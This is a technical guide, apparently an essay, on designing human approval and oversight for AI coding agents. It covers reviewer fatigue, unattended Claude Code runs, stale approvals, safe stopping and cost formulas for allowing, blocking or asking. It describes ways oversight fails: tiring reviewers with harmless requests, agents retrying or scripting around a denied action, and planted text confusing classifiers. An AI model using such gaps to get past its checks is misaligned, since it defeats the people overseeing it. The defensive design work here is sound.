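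$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr).$$

With $C = 25$, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, but the catch rate falls to half by the 50th and is a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 sample actions, many deliberately difficult, which a language model had scored for risk. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, the figure fell to 42%, even though some dangerous actions now ran without review.

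Turan acknowledges that the best rate lies below 100% because he assumed that reviewers tire in this way, which he hasn't measured in people. He also assumed a reviewer who starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% even early in a session. For reviewers like them, limiting prompts would preserve a poor catch rate, and the larger gain would have to come from better prompts or better-placed reviewers.

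An attacker who can make an agent request many harmless actions can tire the reviewer before the harmful one arrives. In Turan's simulation, a system that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless requests. A system that escalated 26% resisted the attack until about 100 requests.

None of these studies establishes a safe number of prompts per hour. A team could find its own limit by copying Anthropic's method and occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request that can't run. If people start to approve the fakes, the limit is too high. When the agent reaches the limit, further risky actions should wait, because allowing them would give an attacker a reason to use up the prompts.

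### Sending rare cases to someone qualified

The person using an agent isn't always the right person to approve its actions. A developer who asks an agent to tidy a database may not know whether the archived orders are under legal dispute, or who else uses the staging copy. If an action could destroy shared data, move money or expose customer records, the approval request should go to someone who is responsible for the system and can refuse without holding up their own work.

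Expertise alone won't make that person attentive. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approvals without close review than other developers, for six of the seven types of action. A database owner who receives 40 requests a day may approve them as quickly as anyone else. She needs few enough requests to investigate each one, time set aside to do it, and a record of what the agent has already done. Only 20% of the surveyed developers kept such a record.

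## When nobody answers: unattended runs and expired approvals

An unattended run is an agent session with nobody present to answer approval requests. Suppose an engineer starts the staging clean-up at 6 p.m. and goes home. By 2 a.m. the agent has removed some temporary tables and requests a call to archive_records to archive 41,200 old orders. No rule covers the tool, so the oversight layer needs a person's decision, but the database owner who is qualified to approve the call may be asleep.

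| Choice | At 2 a.m. | At 8 a.m. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deny and continue | The agent skips the orders and starts the next task | The engineer finds a partly finished job and a refusal |
| Pause and save | The run waits at the call, and the software stores its state | The engineer finds a question about a database that may have changed |
| Stop the run | The process ends | The engineer finds unfinished work, perhaps halfway through a change |
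| Treat silence as a yes | archive_records runs | The engineer finds out what archiving means |

The choice between denying and pausing depends on the tasks that follow. If the next task is to rebuild an index, the agent can skip the orders and continue. If the next task is to drop the old orders table, which the plan assumes is empty by then, continuing could destroy the only copy of those orders. The engineer has to write this dependency into the plan or make the run pause.

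### Claude Code with no user present

Developers can run Claude Code without an interactive session, with the command `claude -p` or from their own program through the Agent SDK. The outcome for archive_records then depends on the permission mode, according to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026.

| Mode | What happens to the call |
| --- | --- |
| Manual | Claude Code denies it unless an allow rule, a hook or a callback approves it |
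| dontAsk | Claude Code denies it unless an allow rule or a hook approves it |
| Auto | The classifier decides |
| bypassPermissions | It runs |

A callback is a function in the developer's program that receives the request and returns a decision. It could send the request to an engineer on night duty, so unattended requests in Manual mode don't have to be refused.

The dontAsk mode never waits for input. It denies any call that would otherwise prompt the user, including calls that match the user's own ask rules, and it denies the tool the agent uses to ask the user questions. If a supplier has marked an MCP tool as needing a person's answer, the mode denies it even when an allow rule matches. The mode suits a build server, where the team knows in advance which commands the job needs.

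Developers should set the mode explicitly, because the default has changed. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic made `claude -p` start in auto mode for users on other companies' cloud services or with telemetry turned off. On 16 October it changed the default to Manual. If a nightly script didn't set a mode, the same script could have had its archive_records call sent to the classifier in early October but denied by the end of the month.

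An ordinary terminal session can also become unattended when its user goes home. If an ask rule matches the next command, the prompt waits until morning and nothing else in that turn gets done. The setting `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`, available since 6 November, makes Claude Code deny such calls and continue. A similar option for automated runs, `--permission-prompts none`, has been available since 2 September.

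By default, a hook that screens calls overnight fails open if it can't start or times out, so a call covered by an allow rule would run without the extra check. In October, Anthropic added the option `onFailure: "block"`, which stops the action if the hook fails.

### Ending the run after repeated blocks

When a Claude Code agent reaches a limit on repeated blocks, the system normally asks the user to step in. When auto mode launched in March 2026, reaching a limit ended the run if there was no user, according to Anthropic and the Claude Code Digest (2026), a third-party summary. According to Anthropic's November documentation, the agent now keeps working instead.

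It is unclear exactly when Anthropic made this change. It isn't among the additions and changes listed in Anthropic's release notes from mid-August to early November, so Anthropic may have made it earlier or recorded it as a bug fix. Anthropic doesn't explain why it made the change, but it introduced a related one in September "so unattended sessions keep going", and the motive may have been the same.

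There is a good reason to keep going. Even a well-behaved agent will eventually collect 20 wrongful blocks, and ending the process would then throw away the rest of the night's work. But an agent that is trying to do something dangerous now gets more attempts. If the classifier misses each attempt with probability $m$, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts gets through is

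$$1-(1-m)^k.$$

With the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured on overeager actions, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 43% for three attempts, 84% for ten and 98% for 20, if attempts are independent. Real attempts resemble one another, so a classifier that blocks one force push will probably block the next, and the true figures should rise more slowly. Still, a limit of three would end many such runs before anything got through, while without a limit the agent can keep trying for the rest of the run.

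The wording of the refusal also affects how an agent uses those extra attempts. From version 2.1.281, released in late September, Anthropic told the agent that a denial covers the outcome and not only the exact command. This ruled out moving the orders with a script after archive_records was refused. Anthropic withdrew that wording on 7 October without giving a reason in the release notes. Anthropic still tells the agent not to work around a block, but the agent has to judge whether a script counts as a workaround.

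A team that wants the old limit can rebuild it outside Claude Code. Since 15 October, the telemetry for each tool decision has included the classifier's verdict, so a supervising program could count the blocks and end the run.

### Pausing a run and resuming it

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can pause a run at a single tool call. The developer marks the tool as needing approval, and the SDK then follows four steps. With archive_records they would go like this:

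1. At 2 a.m. the model proposes the call. The SDK records an interruption and doesn't run the tool.
2. The run returns to the developer's program with a list of interruptions and a resumable state, which the program converts to text and stores.
3. At 8 a.m. the engineer approves or rejects the call, and the program attaches her decision to the state.
4. The program resumes the same run from that state. It doesn't send the agent a new message.

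Because the run is the same, the agent doesn't have to reconstruct what it was doing from a message such as "yes, go ahead". The decision applies to one particular pending call, so the agent can't mistake it for permission to do something else. The same pattern works when the request comes from a second agent that is doing part of the job for the first.

In OpenAI's short example, a customer service agent tries to cancel an order. The program loops through the interruptions, prints each tool's name and immediately approves the call, with no person involved. That is fine for showing how the functions fit together, but a developer who copied the loop into a nightly job would have a system that treats the lack of an answer as approval. Anyone reading the code quickly would take the loop for an approval step.

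The program also must not lose the answer. On 6 October, Anthropic fixed a bug in which Claude Code's cloud sessions could drop users' answers to permission prompts. If the engineer's 8 a.m. approval is lost this way, she will think the work has restarted while the agent is still waiting. If the program stored her decision before resuming the run and told her when the call had finished, she could tell that her approval had been lost.

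For companies that run Claude Code sessions on their own machines, a time limit used to kill a session that was only waiting for its user and report it as a failure. Since 3 September, the time limit has instead released the machine and left the session paused, ready for the user's next message.

### How long a request should wait

A saved run can wait indefinitely, which isn't always desirable. OpenAI's guide describes no expiry date for a stored approval request, so the developer has to add one. How long a request stays open is separate from how long an approval remains valid once given. An engineer might approve a call within a minute, but if the agent's machine is down until the evening, her approval could be ten hours old when the call runs.

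Deadlines vary widely among the systems that set them. GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs on code repositories, fails a job that nobody approves within 30 days. In Slack channels, Claude's cards for confirming a settings change stay open for 30 minutes. Anthropic raised that limit from ten minutes in October.

In auto mode and bypassPermissions mode, Claude Code prompts the user before running a recognised command to delete a critical path, such as the user's home folder. If nobody answers the prompt in the terminal within two minutes, Anthropic says, Claude Code denies the command and tells the agent what to do instead. Any keypress stops the countdown, so a user who is reading the command has time to decide. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code stops prompting and denies these deletions immediately until the user sends a new message.

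This is a sensible use of a short deadline. The prompt delays an unattended run by at most six minutes, and going unanswered three times is good evidence that nobody is there. The effect of switching off the limit is less obvious. An administrator might set `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_DANGEROUS_RM_TIMEOUT` to give people more time. This works in bypassPermissions mode, but in auto mode the classifier decides instead.

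Every approval deadline needs a default outcome in case nobody answers. For a call that changes data, the default should usually be denial, unless that would leave the work half done. The expired request should also close permanently. If an engineer clicks "approve" at 9 a.m. on a request that expired at 3 a.m., the program should create a new request with current details.

Some unanswered prompts matter less, such as Claude Code's request for consent to billing. With a remote client connected, Claude Code used to wait 60 seconds for an answer and then continue on the default model. Now an unanswered prompt can end the turn. Continuing was convenient for someone who had stepped away from a small task, but a user who wanted a particular model for a risky migration might have preferred to find the job waiting.

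When nobody is there to answer, the agent may also resolve an ambiguous instruction itself. Auto mode encourages it to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt explicitly relies on them. If the engineer wrote "archive the old orders" without a cutoff date, the agent may choose one while she is away. She can prevent that by specifying the date before she leaves.

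A tool's server may send the user a question during a call. If nobody answers and the call times out in a non-interactive session, Claude Code now tells the agent that no answer came and that it shouldn't repeat the call. Without that message, the agent could reasonably treat the timeout as a network fault and try again, even though there would still be nobody to answer.

### How an approval goes stale

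The saved state records the run. It doesn't hold the database still. Between the request at 2 a.m. and the approval at 8 a.m., any of the following could happen:

- A nightly job replaces the staging database with a fresh copy of the live one, which undoes the agent's earlier steps.
- More orders become a year old, so the same query selects more than 41,200.
- The company's lawyers put some of the orders under a legal hold.
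- The supplier changes archive_records so that it deletes the originals.
- A colleague sees the stalled job and archives half of the orders by hand.

The engineer approves the call based on the state of the database at 2 a.m., but the database may have changed by the time the run resumes and the call executes. Her approval wasn't mistaken, and the agent hasn't changed its request.

For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to compare each sensitive call with the approved scope before it runs. The comparison covers the target, the action, the tool's arguments, the identity making the call and the agreed period for the work. The same checks suit an approval that has waited overnight, with a few additions:

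1. The tool, its arguments and its target are exactly those in the request.
2. The tool's definition still matches the fingerprint stored when the request was made.
3. The affected data is the same, which the program can test by comparing the number of orders and a version number for the table.
4. No new restriction applies, such as a legal hold.
5. The approver still has authority over the database, and the agent is still using the account named in the request.
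6. The approval hasn't expired, and nobody has already used it or done the work another way.

If a check fails, the program should ask again and show what has changed, for example, "You approved 41,200 orders; the query now selects 41,260." The engineer can answer this in a few seconds.

The data could still change between the last check and the call. To reduce that risk, the request can list the 41,200 order numbers instead of a rule such as "older than a year", so that the call can't reach any other orders. If the supplier of archive_records has built in a version check, the tool can also take the table's version number and stop if it has changed. Otherwise, the engineer can lock the table during the call, if the company can do without it for that long.

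Claude Code applies some of these ideas. It can deny a call whose input changed after review, and an approval given in conversation covers only the destructive action the user named. When the user switches permission mode while the classifier is checking an action, Claude Code discards the verdict if the new mode wouldn't have required the check. Anthropic says that since 30 October, users can't approve an action from the list of recent blocks unless they can read the whole call, even if the terminal window is just too short to show it.

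Prohibitions can be lost as well. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier treats it as a reason to block deployment, and the agent can't lift the block by deciding that the review has happened. However, the classifier rereads the instruction from the conversation at every check, and the instruction may disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. The risk is greater overnight because, since October, Claude Code has also shortened conversations of more than 200,000 tokens after they have been idle for about 54 minutes. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any prohibition that must hold.

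Moving a session to another machine creates a similar risk, because the new machine might restore the permissions without the restrictions. Since 6 November, if Claude Code can't carry over all of a cloud session's deny and ask rules, it drops the session's allow rules too, and the user may have to approve actions again.

### Stopping without leaving a mess

A run can also stop because the supervising program ends it, the machine shuts down or a time limit expires. A clean stop leaves the work in a state that is safe to leave unattended. For the orders, that means each one is in exactly one place, where the application can find it.

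The simplest approach is to arrange the work so that it can stop safely at most points. The agent could copy the orders to the archive table, compare the two sets, switch the application over and leave the originals for a person to delete the next day. If the run stops during the copying, the application keeps working because it still uses the old table. This plan only works if the agent knows that archive_records copies orders rather than moving them. If it moves them, the agent can work in 42 batches of up to 1,000 and record the order numbers before and after each batch, but the application would have to search both tables in the meantime. After a sudden stop, only the last batch is in doubt, and the agent can look up those orders before it repeats anything.

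If an unattended run has to stop between two steps that belong together, it will usually have to undo the first, because the second may need an approval that nobody is there to give. Before she leaves, the engineer should therefore write an allow rule for the command that switches the application back. She should also test the command, so that it doesn't run for the first time at 2 a.m. without anyone knowing whether it works.

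She also needs to know how the agent's software stops commands. When another program tells a `claude -p` run to terminate, Claude Code ends any commands that are still running, whether or not they are at a safe point. In unattended sessions, background commands also have a time limit of 30 minutes by default and two hours at most. A script that needs 45 minutes to move the orders would stop two thirds of the way through unless the agent had asked for a longer limit. Claude Code tells the agent when this happens, but the agent then has to work out which orders have moved.

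Anthropic's software for running sessions on a company's own machines can shut down more gently. With an option added in August, it keeps serving its current sessions for a set number of minutes after the signal to stop, parks any that remain and then exits. A supervising program could handle the database job similarly by asking the agent to stop after its current batch and forcing it to stop only if that fails.

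A lost connection to the model can also stop a run. If the connection drops partway through a response, the model may already have finished writing some tool calls. Anthropic says that Claude Code doesn't resend the request then, because the same calls could run twice. It keeps what the model finished, runs the completed calls and continues from their results.

Saved checkpoints can undo only some of an agent's changes. Claude Code's `/rewind` command restores files that the agent changed with its editing tools, but not files it changed with shell commands, including, since 22 October, the common command `sed -i`. It can't restore database rows either. To restore those, the engineer needs a backup from just before the run and a way to keep legitimate changes that people make afterwards.

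Stopping an agent doesn't always stop the work it started. Since 30 September, the Stop button in Claude Code's VS Code extension has ended only the current turn, and the user has to stop background agents one by one. A remote server may also keep running archive_records after the agent has stopped, so stopping everything requires a way to cancel the job on the server or revoke the agent's database access.

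### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Killing the process midway through the migration probably wouldn't meet that standard, because it would leave the application searching an empty table. The Act doesn't define a safe state, so the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) has to work out what it means for each use.

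Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. Under the article, technical redundancy can provide this robustness and may include backup or fail-safe plans, so a fail-safe plan is one way to comply but isn't itself required. The article doesn't specify whether a system should allow or block an action when a check fails.

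Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI used in areas the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The articles would not normally cover an agent that tidies a staging database, but they probably would if a company used the same agent to rank job applicants. A company that repurposes a general agent in this way takes on the provider's duties.

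These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas. For AI in regulated products, they now begin on 2 August 2028.

Article 14 also says people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively for as long as it is in use. It doesn't require someone to approve every action, so it doesn't rule out an overnight run. But if the only person who can press the stop button is asleep, the provider and the company using the system would have to explain how anyone could oversee it during that time.

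## Calculating when to allow, block or ask

When the oversight layer can't decide whether to allow a call, the better default depends on how often each kind of mistake happens and how serious it is. A team can estimate both, at least roughly. The basic method comes from research on character-reading machines, which also had to handle marks they couldn't identify.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) studied machines that read characters. He assigned a loss to a correct reading, to each kind of misreading and to a rejection, in which the machine declines to name the character. In 1970 he published the rule that a classifier should decline to answer when the loss from declining is less than the expected loss from answering.

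Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, declining to answer has a loss of $c$, and the classifier estimates that an action is harmful with probability $p$. If it picks the likelier label, it is wrong with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is smaller. It should therefore decline when $p$ is between $c$ and $1-c$. With $c$ = 0.2, it answers "harmless" below 0.2 and "harmful" above 0.8, and declines in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need the exact probability, because 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to the answer "harmful".

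The rule needs two changes for tool calls. The two thresholds can't be symmetrical, because wrongly allowing a deletion can do hundreds of times as much harm as wrongly blocking one. The rule must also account for reviewers' mistakes, because a reviewer has to decide whenever the system declines to.

### Three expected costs

Six quantities are enough for a first calculation:

- $p$ is the chance that the action is harmful.
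- $H$ is the harm it does if it is.
- $B$ is the cost of blocking a harmless action.
- $A$ is the cost of asking a reviewer.
- $r$ is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops.
- $f$ is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses.

| Choice | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| Allow | $pH$ |
| Block | $(1-p)B$ |
| Ask | $A + p(1-r)H + (1-p)fB$ |

The downside of asking consists of the reviewer's time, the harm from dangerous actions they approve, and the work lost when they refuse harmless ones.

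In this invented example, measured in minutes of people's time, $H$ is 10,000, about a month of one person's work, and $A$ is 0.5. The value of $B$ is 15, an average over very different cases. In the Codex snapshot, four of seven denied actions continued by another route and three stopped for the user. If a detour takes two minutes and a stop takes 32, the average is about 15. A reasonable guess for $f$ is 0.03, because users refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts and most prompts are probably harmless.

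The table uses two values for $r$ from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, 0.136 for the testers and 0.89 for auto mode. The auto mode rate can also be used for any reviewer as good as that classifier. The calculation uses the unrounded rates.

| | $p$ = 0.001 | $p$ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| Block | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| Ask, $r$ = 0.136 | 9.6 | 87.4 |
| Ask, $r$ = 0.89 | 2.1 | 12.0 |

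Asking the inattentive reviewer is barely better than allowing everything when one action in 1,000 is harmful. When one in 100 is harmful, it leads to almost six times as much loss as blocking, and nearly all of that loss is harm from actions the reviewer approves. Asking the careful reviewer leads to the smallest loss in both columns, though at $p$ = 0.01 it is only three minutes less than the loss from blocking.

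### How attentive the reviewer has to be

Without a reviewer, allowing is cheaper than blocking as long as $p$ is below $B/(H+B)$, which is 0.15% in the example, or one action in 668. With a reviewer, asking is the cheapest of the three choices when

$$\frac{A+fB}{rH+fB} \;<\; p \;<\; \frac{(1-f)B-A}{(1-r)H+(1-f)B}.$$

Below this range, harm is too unlikely to justify asking the reviewer, and above it, the reviewer would let too much harm through. The next table gives the ranges for two levels of harm, with the other figures unchanged.

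| | $H$ = 200 (a backup can restore the data) | $H$ = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowing beats blocking below | 7.0% | 0.15% |
| Asking is cheapest, $r$ = 0.89 | 0.53% to 38% | 0.011% to 1.3% |
| Asking is cheapest, $r$ = 0.136 | 3.4% to 7.5% | 0.070% to 0.16% |

For an irreversible action, asking a careful reviewer is the best choice across a more than hundredfold range of $p$, so a rough estimate of $p$ is enough. With an inattentive reviewer, that range is little more than twofold, and few teams could estimate $p$ well enough to tell whether an action falls within it.

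For some reviewers the range disappears altogether. Asking can be the cheapest choice at some value of $p$ only if

$$A < (r-f)\,\frac{HB}{H+B}.$$

The fraction on the right is about 15 minutes in the example, so $r$ has to exceed $f$ by at least 3.3 percentage points. After 50 or more prompts, Anthropic's testers stopped about 5% of dangerous commands. If they also refused 3% of harmless ones, the gap would be only two points, so the layer would do better to decide by itself than to ask them, however dangerous or safe the action.

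### What a question costs

Half a minute covers reading and answering a prompt, but not the time before somebody notices it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separately counts the interruption, the answering time, and the delay while the task waits. In its model, time is divided into periods and the person is available in each one with probability $a$, so a single question waits $1/a$ periods on average.

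Suppose a person checks on their agents in one ten-minute period out of four, so the average wait is 40 minutes. If each minute of delay is worth three seconds of someone's time, the wait adds two minutes to $A$, raising it from 0.5 to 2.5. Asking would then be worthwhile only if the reviewer's $r$ exceeded $f$ by at least about 17 percentage points. A reviewer who stops only 13.6% of dangerous actions would therefore not be worth asking at any level of risk.

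Waiting for an answer does less harm if the agent can do other work in the meantime. Wang and colleagues show that such an agent can be better off asking sooner, because the person may answer while it is busy. When several agents share one person, the best question to answer next depends on all the questions waiting, so a priority score calculated for each agent separately can't always give the best order. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, its average losses were 18% to 31% lower than those of three standard rules for when to ask.

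The agent can also look for the answer itself. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the company's records explain what archive_records does, and each search has a 50% chance of finding the explanation if it exists. In their model, the first search has a 30% chance of succeeding. If earlier searches fail, the chance falls to 21% for the second and 14% for the third, because each failure makes it likelier that the records hold no explanation. The model assumes that what the agent finds and what the person answers are both correct. What the agent finds is doubtful if the tool's supplier wrote the only description, and the tester study gives reason to doubt the person's answer.

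A team can also cap the number of questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) combines a cap per session with a penalty for each question, based on how demanding and how justified the question is. Asking for a shopper's unstated size can be justified, but asking for a price listed on the product page is avoidable. Under a cap, the agent should save its questions for the calls where asking reduces expected loss the most. Other calls within the asking range may then have to be delayed or refused.

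Choosing when to ask is a separate problem. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy et al., 2025) models a long task as a series of steps, any of which the agent may get wrong. At a checkpoint, the user checks the latest result. If it is wrong, they find the first bad step, correct it and wait while the agent redoes the rest. In the paper's shopping task, the agent got each of eight steps right 87.5% of the time, so it would get all eight right only 34% of the time.

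The model chooses the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 229 seconds on average with these checkpoints and 265 seconds with a check only at the end. The checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, but when it came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer.

Zhou and colleagues count only time, and they assume that the agent can redo a bad step. If the agent deletes the only copy of an order, redoing the step won't bring it back. They suggest that future work explore mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

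### Why the risk depends on the failure

A check that fails for reasons unrelated to the action is not evidence about the action. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language model services. An infrastructure fault affects whatever the agents happen to be doing, so $p$ stays at its ordinary level.

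Other failures are more common with harmful actions, and they should raise the estimate. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{failure rate on harmful actions}}{\text{failure rate on harmless actions}}.$$

For an outage that nobody caused on purpose, the last fraction is 1. But if unreadable answers are ten times as common when the action is harmful, perhaps because attackers plant text that confuses the classifier, an unreadable answer raises $p$ from 0.1% to about 1%. This moves us from the first column of the cost example to the second, where blocking is much better than allowing.

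An unknown tool or a command that the layer can't interpret may also be riskier than average, because nobody has checked what it does and an attacker has a reason to choose something the rules don't cover. But many new tools only look things up, so the ratio could be small for a particular company.

If a check times out after partly finishing, the completed part can still help estimate the risk. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Code's quick filter flagged 8.5% of harmless calls and 93.4% of overeager ones. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, a flag raises the chance that a call is harmful from 0.1% to 1.1%. A timeout in the second stage therefore calls for more caution than one before the first stage, because the filter has already flagged the call, although both appear in a log as "no verdict".

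### Can the classifier supply the probability?

Many classifiers return a score between 0 and 1. A system can use this score as $p$ only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 5% of the actions scored 0.05 turn out to be harmful. Researchers measure calibration error by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guard models, classifiers that screen prompts and replies for harmful content, tended to be overconfident. Even two of the better ones had average errors above 10%. The problem persists in newer models. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), 13 guard models had average errors on new benchmarks ranging from 8.75%, for the paper's own model, to 25.77%.

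These errors are much larger than the thresholds in the example, where the choice between allowing and blocking an irreversible action depends on whether $p$ is above 0.15%. An average over a whole benchmark doesn't show how accurate the lowest scores are, and the guards were judging text, not tool calls. Still, an oversight system shouldn't treat a raw score of 0.001 as one chance in 1,000 unless testing supports it.

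A better-calibrated score can help show which cases to pass to a second reviewer. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested a guard with a calibration error of 4.3%, which a simple adjustment reduced to 1.5%. When the guard passed on the half of its cases in which it was least confident, its error rate fell from 17.2% on all cases to 5.5% on those it kept. It would therefore have been wrong on about 29% of the cases it passed on, where a second reviewer would be most useful. The scores of a guard that reasons in writing before it answers were almost no help in choosing which cases to pass on, because 99.8% of them were practically 0 or 1.

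Some designs have the model rate its own uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025), the system sends a request to a security officer if either the request's risk score or the model's stated uncertainty passes a threshold. But uncertainty alone is a poor reason to interrupt someone. If the worst outcome of an action is a wasted minute, it is better to let the action run, even when the model cannot tell whether it is harmful.

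The alternative is to estimate $p$ from past cases, but an average over all of them can hide the dangerous ones. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that change one input of a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment. In one benchmark, a control designed to keep the average violation rate below 10% achieved 2.9%, yet it let through every altered recipient or other target. The average was low because it included many harmless inputs.

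They therefore set a separate limit for each type of input, and a team could likewise estimate $p$ separately for each type of failure. The difficulty is getting enough examples of each type. With $n$ past cases, their method can't certify a risk below $1/(n+1)$, so certifying 0.15% would take at least 666 cases of the same kind. For passwords and other credentials, Rahman and colleagues had at most 22, so they could certify a risk no lower than about 4.3%.

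Chow's rule has the same weakness. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to obtain in practice. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), separate thresholds for each class give a better trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. This supports choosing an oversight layer's thresholds for allowing and blocking by testing them on real cases instead of relying on the formula alone.

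### When blocking does damage

The formula for blocking includes only the time wasted by a refusal. In the half-finished database migration, a refusal also leaves the application searching an empty table. Let $D$ be the damage from stopping at that point. The expected loss from blocking is then $(1-p)B + D$, and the loss from asking increases by $D$ each time the reviewer refuses.

Suppose $D$ is 200 minutes and $p$ is 0.01. The loss from blocking is now 215 minutes, and the loss from allowing is still 100. Asking the careful reviewer gives a loss of about 20 minutes, and asking the inattentive one about 94. Allowing now has a smaller loss than blocking until $p$ passes 2.1%. That threshold was previously 0.15%.

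This is a better reason to prepare the undo command than to let the second step run. If the agent can switch the application back with a loss of only five minutes, $D$ falls from 200 to 5 and the threshold drops to 0.2%. Asking can also cause damage, because the application stays broken until the reviewer answers. If the staff lose a total of five minutes for each minute it is broken, a 40-minute wait does as much damage as a refusal.

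Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch off their protection, so blocking also leads to harm later. Suppose one wrongful block in 1,000 leads a user to turn off the check for their next 1,000 calls. At $p$ = 0.001, a check that stops 89% of harmful actions would have prevented about 8,900 minutes of harm over those calls. Dividing that harm among the 1,000 wrongful blocks adds about nine minutes to the 15 already lost to each one.

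### Timeouts and outages

If 1% of the 720 reviews in the Codex snapshot are too slow, about seven time out. If each is retried once and retries fail independently, also 1% of the time, an average of about 0.07 actions remain unresolved, or one in every 14 batches of 720 reviews.

However, failures often occur together. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of 156 severe incidents in language model services, notes that incidents can disrupt thousands of requests. Suppose 0.8% of the reviews fail during outages and the other 0.2% fail at random. An immediate retry fixes nearly all the random failures but none of the outage failures, so almost six of the seven actions still have no verdict. A layer should retry once or twice and then stop treating each failure as a separate event.

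Some timeouts happen because the deadline is too short. The reasoning guard that Na tested took a median of 10.1 seconds on one graphics processor. With a ten-second limit, such as PolicyGuard's default, slightly more than half of its checks would end without a verdict, and retries would mostly be just as slow. The single-pass guard answered in 68 milliseconds. Retrying a check that did return a verdict also rarely changes the result, since generating the reasoning again changed only 2.5% of the reasoning guard's verdicts on text.

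People can't take over for the reviewer during a long outage, because 720 reviews at 20 seconds each would take four hours of uninterrupted work. They could handle the seven reviews that time out on an ordinary day in less than two and a half minutes.

The time lost to blocking also adds up differently in an outage, because everyone is waiting for the same repair. In a half-hour outage, each person loses at most half an hour, however many of their requests are refused. A separate refusal may lose someone 15 minutes, but multiplying that by 60 refusals in the same outage would give the wrong total of 15 hours.

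If an agent makes two calls a minute that would normally be checked, each with $p$ = 0.001 and $H$ = 10,000, letting them run unchecked causes 20 minutes of expected harm for every minute of outage. Holding the calls until the check is working again would prevent about 18 minutes of that harm and delay the user by at most one minute. Holding therefore leads to a much smaller expected loss during an outage, even though allowing a single call at this level of risk was slightly better than blocking it.

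For calls with $H$ = 200, the expected harm is 0.4 minutes for each minute of outage. If the user can do nothing else until the agent resumes, letting those calls run is expected to lose less time than holding them. This calculation justifies gateways that allow low-risk actions during an outage and hold the others. It fails if an attacker caused the outage, because $p$ is then no longer at its ordinary level.

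### Defaults by failure and reversibility

The calculations suggest the starting points in the table below. A tool call that sends private data outside the company belongs in the last column, even if it changes nothing.

| Why there is no decision | Reads ordinary data | Makes a change that a backup can restore | Can't be undone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check timed out | Retry, then allow and log | Retry, then allow and log | Retry, then hold |
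| The check is down | Allow and log | Allow, log and review later; hold if an attack is plausible | Hold until the check returns |
| The answer was unreadable, or a first stage flagged the call and the second timed out | Retry, then allow and log | Retry, then ask a second reviewer | Retry, then ask a second reviewer; block unless one approves |
| The tool is unknown | Run it with an account that can only read | Run it on a disposable copy, or ask whoever connected it | Block it and ask whoever connected it |
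| The user's permission is unclear | Allow | Ask the user | Ask the user; no answer means no |

The layer usually can't determine which column applies to an unknown tool, so it should use the last one unless a sandbox, a restricted account or a tested backup limits the damage. The tool archive_records therefore starts in the last column and moves to the middle one once the engineer has confirmed that a backup covers the orders. If a call falls between two linked steps, "hold" and "block" also mean running the prepared undo command.

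A company should put its own figures into the formulas before adopting the table. For example, if a team needs two days to restore data from backup instead of three hours, many "reversible" changes would move into the last column.

### Inputs that nobody has measured well

$p$ is the least well-supported number in the calculation. Anthropic's published harm rates can't be used to estimate it because they cover only flagged sessions, and neither can OpenAI's tests, which are mostly synthetic. Anthropic also warns against reading the 7% miss rate from Apollo's synthetic attacks as the rate on real traffic. Setting a default requires an estimate of $p$ for each type of failure, and nobody has published good ones.

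Estimates of $H$ are hardly better. Incident reports describe what went wrong but seldom quantify the damage, and a few disasters may account for most of the total. An average of 10,000 minutes could come from many moderate losses or from one that ruined a company. A company that couldn't survive such a loss should be more cautious than the formula suggests.

The best figure for $r$ comes from the tester study, and it may be much too low for a database owner who gets one well-explained question a week. The figure for $f$ comes from different people doing different work, so the two together don't describe any actual reviewer.

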